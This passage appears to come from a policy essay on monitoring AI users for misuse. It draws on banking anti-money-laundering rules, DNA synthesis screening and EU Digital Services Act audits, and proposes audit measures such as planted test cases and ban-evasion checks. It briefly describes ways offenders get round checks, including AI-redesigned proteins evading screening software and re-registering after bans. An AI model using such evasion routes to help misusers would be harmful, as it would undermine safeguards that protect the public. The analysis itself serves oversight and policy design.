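Banks sometimes close the accounts of an entire group because it would cost too much to work out which members are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns $2,000 a year from a small money-transfer firm and spends $1,500 monitoring it. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the firm's customers will get the bank fined $10 million, the expected fine is $1,000 a year. The bank loses $500 a year on average, so it has a reason to close the account even though the firm is almost certainly honest.

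In 2013 the British bank Barclays said it would close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer firms, citing the risk of money laundering. One was Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia, where many families depended on payments from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure. Closing such accounts may also make crime harder to detect if the money then moves in cash or through firms with weaker checks.

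Cannabis businesses in the United States have a similar problem, because the drug is legal in many states but not under federal law. Banks that serve them must file suspicious-activity reports even when they see nothing unusual. About 13% of these reports record that the bank has dropped a client, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). This is weaker evidence of blanket exclusion, because a bank may have had good reason to drop a particular client and because 816 banks and 182 credit unions were filing such reports in 2024.

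A customer who loses an account may never find out why, because banks must keep their suspicious-activity reports secret. But in 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 leaked FinCEN documents, most of them such reports.

Judge and Kashyap describe a conflict between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and giving everyone access to banking, although they think the current system could do better on all three. AI companies face the same incentives as banks. If a law punished them heavily for one dangerous user but not for turning away a thousand honest ones, the cheapest response would be to refuse anyone from certain countries, in certain professions or without an employer. A regulator could counter this by requiring companies to publish how many applicants they reject and by giving rejected applicants an independent appeal.

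### Why a bank has more control than an AI company

Bank checks are harder to avoid than an AI provider's checks because Martin needs an account with a licensed institution to receive a normal business payment, and the government can fine or close that institution. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. A user banned by an AI provider may have a free substitute, such as the open-weight model Martin can run at home.

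Criminals still found ways around the banks' checks. As the US government examined bank transactions more closely, lawmakers realised that criminals could move dirty money to less regulated businesses, such as money-transfer firms. Congress extended the rules to them in 1994, but Judge and Kashyap report that these businesses are still supervised much less closely than banks. Launderers also split cash deposits into amounts below $10,000, and Congress made that a crime. If these tactics are a problem even where institutions need licences, they will be a bigger problem for AI models that anyone can copy.

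Banks' checks also apply whatever AI model a fraudster uses, because the stolen money has to reach an account. Improving checks on new bank accounts and freezing stolen payments faster may therefore do more to reduce fraud than identifying everyone who uses a chatbot.

### Checking the sequence and the customer

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. A careful company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and verifies who the customer is. If the sequence matches something dangerous, an employee should find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it before the company ships anything.

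In DNA synthesis, checking the ordered sequence and checking the customer's identity make up for each other's weaknesses. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a virus, but the sequence alone won't show that. An identity check alone could miss a dangerous order from a customer with excellent credentials.

Outside tests have found serious gaps in DNA synthesis screening. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless separately, so the test doesn't show that an amateur could have made the virus. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most of them, but not all.

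At the end of 2025, the US, UK and EU still had no general legal requirement in force for every DNA synthesis provider to both screen sequences and verify customers. In 2024 the Biden administration told companies to make both checks, but its framework relied on federally funded researchers buying only from companies that complied. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework in May 2025, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for mandatory screening, customer verification and data sharing between providers. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which still needed approval from the European Parliament and member states.

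Like DNA companies, AI companies can check both the request and the person making it, especially for dangerous biology. But DNA companies have several advantages. A DNA sequence describes the exact product the customer will receive, while the answer to a chatbot question may have many uses. A DNA company can hold an order for a week to investigate, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds. And if the DNA company refuses an order, the customer still has no DNA. A laboratory with its own DNA-making machine can get around a refusal, so screening has to cover the machines too.

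Screening DNA orders also protects against people who use unmonitored AI. A biological design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and for many designs that requires ordering DNA. Closing the gaps that the tests found would reduce the danger from open-weight models without monitoring anybody's prompts.

### A three-tier check for biological AI tools

Some AI tools predict the shapes of proteins or design new ones. A filter can compare their output with known pathogens, but it may miss a dangerous design that resembles nothing in the database, and no program can reliably predict whether a new protein is harmful. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore proposes an approach inspired by banks, in which providers screen the tool's output and also decide whether they trust the user.

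In Tier I, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and vouches for the proposed use. Independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them. The tool's provider decides which institutions to trust and sets stricter requirements for more dangerous tools. The provider also rejects anyone on government lists of sanctioned people and terrorist groups.

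In Tier II, software compares each design with known pathogens and harmful functions. If someone developing an influenza vaccine produces a sequence resembling a viral protein, a reviewer can see that it fits the stated project. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria (the parts of cells that supply energy) produces the same sequence, the provider can freeze the output and investigate.

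In Tier III, the provider looks for patterns over time, such as repeated flags or work that no longer matches the stated purpose. A human reviewer must approve any suspension. Providers would also share lists of people and institutions that have lost access, so that an offender couldn't simply move to another service.

This approach suits biology better than fraud, because most people who design proteins already work at an institution that supervises them. Reviewers can also compare the work with its declared purpose, which they can't do for an ordinary chatbot user. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, similarly recommends matching access to a tool's risk. It proposes criteria for legitimate users and practices for verifying them.

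Feldman and colleagues are too confident about the banking precedent, which they call a "proven model". They point out that payment systems handle huge volumes despite identity checks. That shows customers can tolerate the checks, but the evidence that the checks reduce crime is much weaker. The shell-company experiment also suggests that intermediaries may not vet customers carefully. Universities want their researchers to have the best tools, so a provider that relied on universities to vet them would need to test whether they ever turn anyone down.

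Institutional approval wouldn't have settled Anthropic's chikungunya case either, because the military institute involved might well have vouched for the applicants. The proposal acknowledges that governments can create front institutions and that a trusted insider can misuse a tool slowly enough to avoid notice. It leaves appeals to each provider, which is a serious omission if providers share exclusion lists, because one company's mistake could shut a scientist out of every major tool.

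Later in 2026 the proposal appeared in *Frontiers in Microbiology*. In that version, Feldman and colleagues state explicitly that user checks should supplement content checks. The scheme still depends on keeping the tools on providers' computers. The first version says that tools covered by it "must not be made open source". It suggests that the US government could make this a condition of research funding or use export controls for the most capable tools. Neither measure would affect copies already downloaded, so the scheme would be most useful for tools that developers haven't yet released.

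## Can companies be audited on how they monitor users?

US banks have to monitor their customers and have their monitoring independently tested. The two strategies against AI misuse could be combined in the same way, with the AI company monitoring its users and an outsider checking whether it catches offenders and treats everyone else fairly. The EU already requires yearly audits of large online platforms, and these audits cover parts of how the platforms police their users.

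### Testing a bank's monitoring

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, as Congress amended it in 2001, a bank's anti-money-laundering programme must include internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit function to test the programme. The testers can be the bank's own employees, provided they don't work on what they test. They typically run the tests every 12 to 18 months and report to the board. Government examiners read their findings and inspect the bank themselves.

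One technique is to sample transactions that the software scored just below its alarm threshold and investigate them as if it had flagged them. If many turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high. An AI company's auditor could do the same with accounts that scored just below the threshold for human review.

Banks don't publish these tests, so outsiders can't tell how often they uncover serious faults. Banks also don't always fix the faults that are found. TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring from January 2018 to April 2024. According to the Justice Department, the bank's internal auditors and regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. An audit of an AI company would therefore need a deadline for fixing faults and a regulator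 willing to punish delay.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online platforms and search engines. The strictest apply to services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission enforces those rules, while national authorities supervise smaller services. The largest services must assess and reduce the risks they create, publish reports on their moderation twice a year, and undergo an independent audit every year.

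The auditors have strong formal powers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a company must give them access to its data (including personal data), systems and staff. They can test the live service by attacking it, and can examine a sample of records if they justify its size. For each duty, they reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative, with "high but not absolute" confidence. But the company chooses its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, and the auditor bases its criteria on the company's benchmarks.

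KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. Nineteen received a negative opinion overall, although 79% of the conclusions on individual duties were positive, up from 72% the year before. The overall opinions are a poor guide to compliance with individual duties. X had no negative conclusion on any duty, but its auditor gave a negative opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into it. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. KPMG has an interest in presenting audits as useful because it performs them itself, including TikTok's in the first round, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026).

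Some of the audited duties closely resemble monitoring AI users. Platforms must suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, but auditors found that some lacked the technology to track repeat offenders. Platforms must also tell the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Auditors found slow escalation and too few keywords for detecting threats. OpenAI had similar problems before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It did not alert the police, and it did not recognise the banned user who came back.

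None of this shows that the platforms became safer. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that the audits and risk assessments measure companies against the Act's list of risks and don't address whether users are safe.

The companies' published figures have problems too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of eight large social media platforms with the 630 million moderation decisions the platforms had sent to an EU database for the second half of 2025. All eight had faults in their data, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database entries. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was about 31 days. The European Commission was still discussing inconsistencies with the companies on December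 2, 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Published totals may be wrong, so an auditor of an AI company should work from the raw records.

### Which AI services does the Act cover?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that it was the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of EU digital safety rules. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function has about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, other chatbots can come under the strict rules if a company builds them into a service the Commission has already designated.

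| Service | Position under the Act | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's search function | Strictest tier, with duties from January 2027 | Yes; first report due by about January 2028 |
| ChatGPT's ordinary chat | Unsettled, though OpenAI includes it in its reports | Unsettled |
| Some features of Claude.ai | General tier | No |
| AI features inside designated services, such as Grok on X | Can fall under the host service's duties | Through the host service's audit |

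Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ordinary chat doesn't necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating such chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If the Commission disagrees, the audit may cover the web pages ChatGPT finds but not the letters Martin writes with it. The Act also deals mainly with illegal content that reaches other people, so it suits a deepfake posted online better than a fraud prepared in a private chat.

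Anthropic and OpenAI already publish reports under the Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025. Its overview describes the company's classifiers, hash matching and bans, and the blocking of illegal web addresses. The figures are in the EU's standard templates, which Anthropic says don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, customised chatbots called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API. OpenAI says it received no orders from national authorities under the Act's reporting rules that year.

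The letter also explains some odd counting rules. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access. For a broad category of reports, it calculates the median response time by taking the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of 2 hours, and two others had 10 reports each with medians of 100 and 200 hours, OpenAI would publish a median of 100 hours, even though it had handled about half of all the reports within 2 hours.

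Error rates are harder to find. In the accuracy and possible error section of its 2024 report, OpenAI wrote that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. That figure doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes, because a score that rises from 0.40 to 0.57 improves by about 42%, and so does one that rises from 0.60 to 0.85.

Outsiders can test some things without the company's help. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU form to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they received one reply in two weeks, and the reply didn't identify which report it answered. This small test measured how OpenAI handled complaints. An auditor would need other tests to find out whether OpenAI detects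 misusers.

### What an auditor could measure

No single number captures the quality of monitoring, but an auditor could combine several.

| Measure | How the auditor could get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted cases caught | Open test accounts and behave like an offender | Real offenders may use other methods |
| Time from first offence to action | Compare the logs with the date of the warning or ban | An average hides the slowest cases |
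| False-positive rate | Re-examine a random sample of flagged accounts, estimate the total number of mistakes, and divide by the number of harmless users | A tiny rate can still affect many people |
| Appeals upheld | Count the reversals and decide a sample of rejected appeals again | A company can lower the figure by rejecting good appeals |
| Banned users who return | Get test accounts banned, then sign up again | The testers may not try the tricks that offenders use |
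| Who read stored conversations | Match each entry in the access log to a recorded reason | The log may miss copies made elsewhere |

An auditor has to examine individual cases as well as totals. For example, the share of appeals that Anthropic upheld more than tripled in early 2026, either because its bans became less accurate or because its reviewers became fairer. An auditor could take rejected appeals from before and after the rise and decide them again without seeing the company's reasoning. If Anthropic had wrongly rejected many appeals in 2025, fairer reviewing would explain at least part of the rise.

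To test whether a company recognizes banned users who return, an auditor could come back after a ban with only a new email address, then with a new payment card as well, and then on a new device. This would show how much an offender has to change before the company loses track of them. Online marketplaces have a similar weakness. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu's penalties applied to single stores, so a trader who ran several could keep selling.

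Auditors need to test staff access to users' conversations separately. They could create an account that seems to belong to a celebrity and see whether any employee opens its conversations without a reason.

A realistic planted threat of violence could send the police to a tester's home, so a few people at the company would have to know about the test and stop the final report. Testers can't upload real child abuse images, but the company could add the digital fingerprints of harmless files to its catalogue and check that its system detects those files.

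### What 300 caught cases would prove

Suppose an auditor plants 300 cases of misuse and the company catches them all. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because the auditor may have been unlucky in the choice of cases. If the company misses a share *m* of such cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all 300 is:

(1 − *m*)^300

If a monitoring system misses 1% of cases, its chance of catching all 300 in a test is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The chance is even smaller at higher miss rates. An auditor who sees a perfect score can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single missed case would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

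The result applies only to misuse like the planted cases. Suppose 80% of real misuse resembles them, and the company misses 1% of it. The other 20% uses methods the auditor didn't think of, and the company misses 70% of that. The company then misses 14.8% of all misuse (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 70%), despite the perfect score.

The test cases also need to vary. If the auditor wrote 10 fraud scripts and reworded each one 30 times, the company's system might treat all 30 versions of a script alike. The test would then provide only about as much evidence as 10 independent cases, and the true miss rate could be as high as 26% even if the system caught every case. Dividing the 300 cases equally among six kinds of misuse would also weaken the result for each kind. If the system caught all 50 cases of one kind, the auditor could say only that the miss rate for that kind was below about 6%.

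Auditors can make surprises less likely by testing with methods that criminals invented after the company last updated its classifiers. They can also use known crimes. When the police establish that an offender used a chatbot, auditors could check whether the company flagged the account and how soon. These cases include methods that no tester imagined, but they leave out offenders who haven't been caught. The audit score also goes out of date quickly, because the company may change its classifiers the following week.

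### Would audits make monitoring worse?

A company can catch more planted cases by banning more people, so auditors need to plant harmless cases too, such as a real supplier telling its customers about a new bank account. Suppose one company catches all 300 planted offenders but also bans 60 of 300 harmless test users, while another catches 285 offenders and bans three harmless users. An audit that counted only catches would rank the first company higher, but for fraud the second is probably better, because honest users vastly outnumber fraudsters. For help with biological weapons, a regulator might reasonably prefer the first. The DSA goes some way towards balancing catches against wrongful bans by having auditors check whether platforms explain their restrictions and handle complaints properly.

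Published results could also help offenders, just as the details of a safeguards audit could. A total such as "97% caught" would be of little use to Martin, but he could exploit a breakdown showing that the company misses half of the frauds written in Portuguese. The auditor could publish the total immediately and give the breakdown to the regulator, then publish the breakdown after a fixed period in which the company must fix the weakness. DSA audit reports already have confidential and public versions.

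The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. An official certificate may make scanning private conversations seem normal, and an auditor may push a company to collect more data. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The auditor may have applied the law correctly, but its finding put pressure on the company to do more identity checks.

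Supporters can reply that AI companies already scan conversations, so without audits users would still be watched and would have only the company's word that it follows its own rules. An auditor can also measure the intrusion, for example by counting how many conversations employees read for each offender they confirm. If employees read 50,000 conversations and found two fraudsters, the company should have to justify that scan or stop it. But an auditor can demand this only if the law limits what companies may collect and read. If the standard covers only the share of offenders caught, the auditor will nearly always have a reason to recommend more monitoring.
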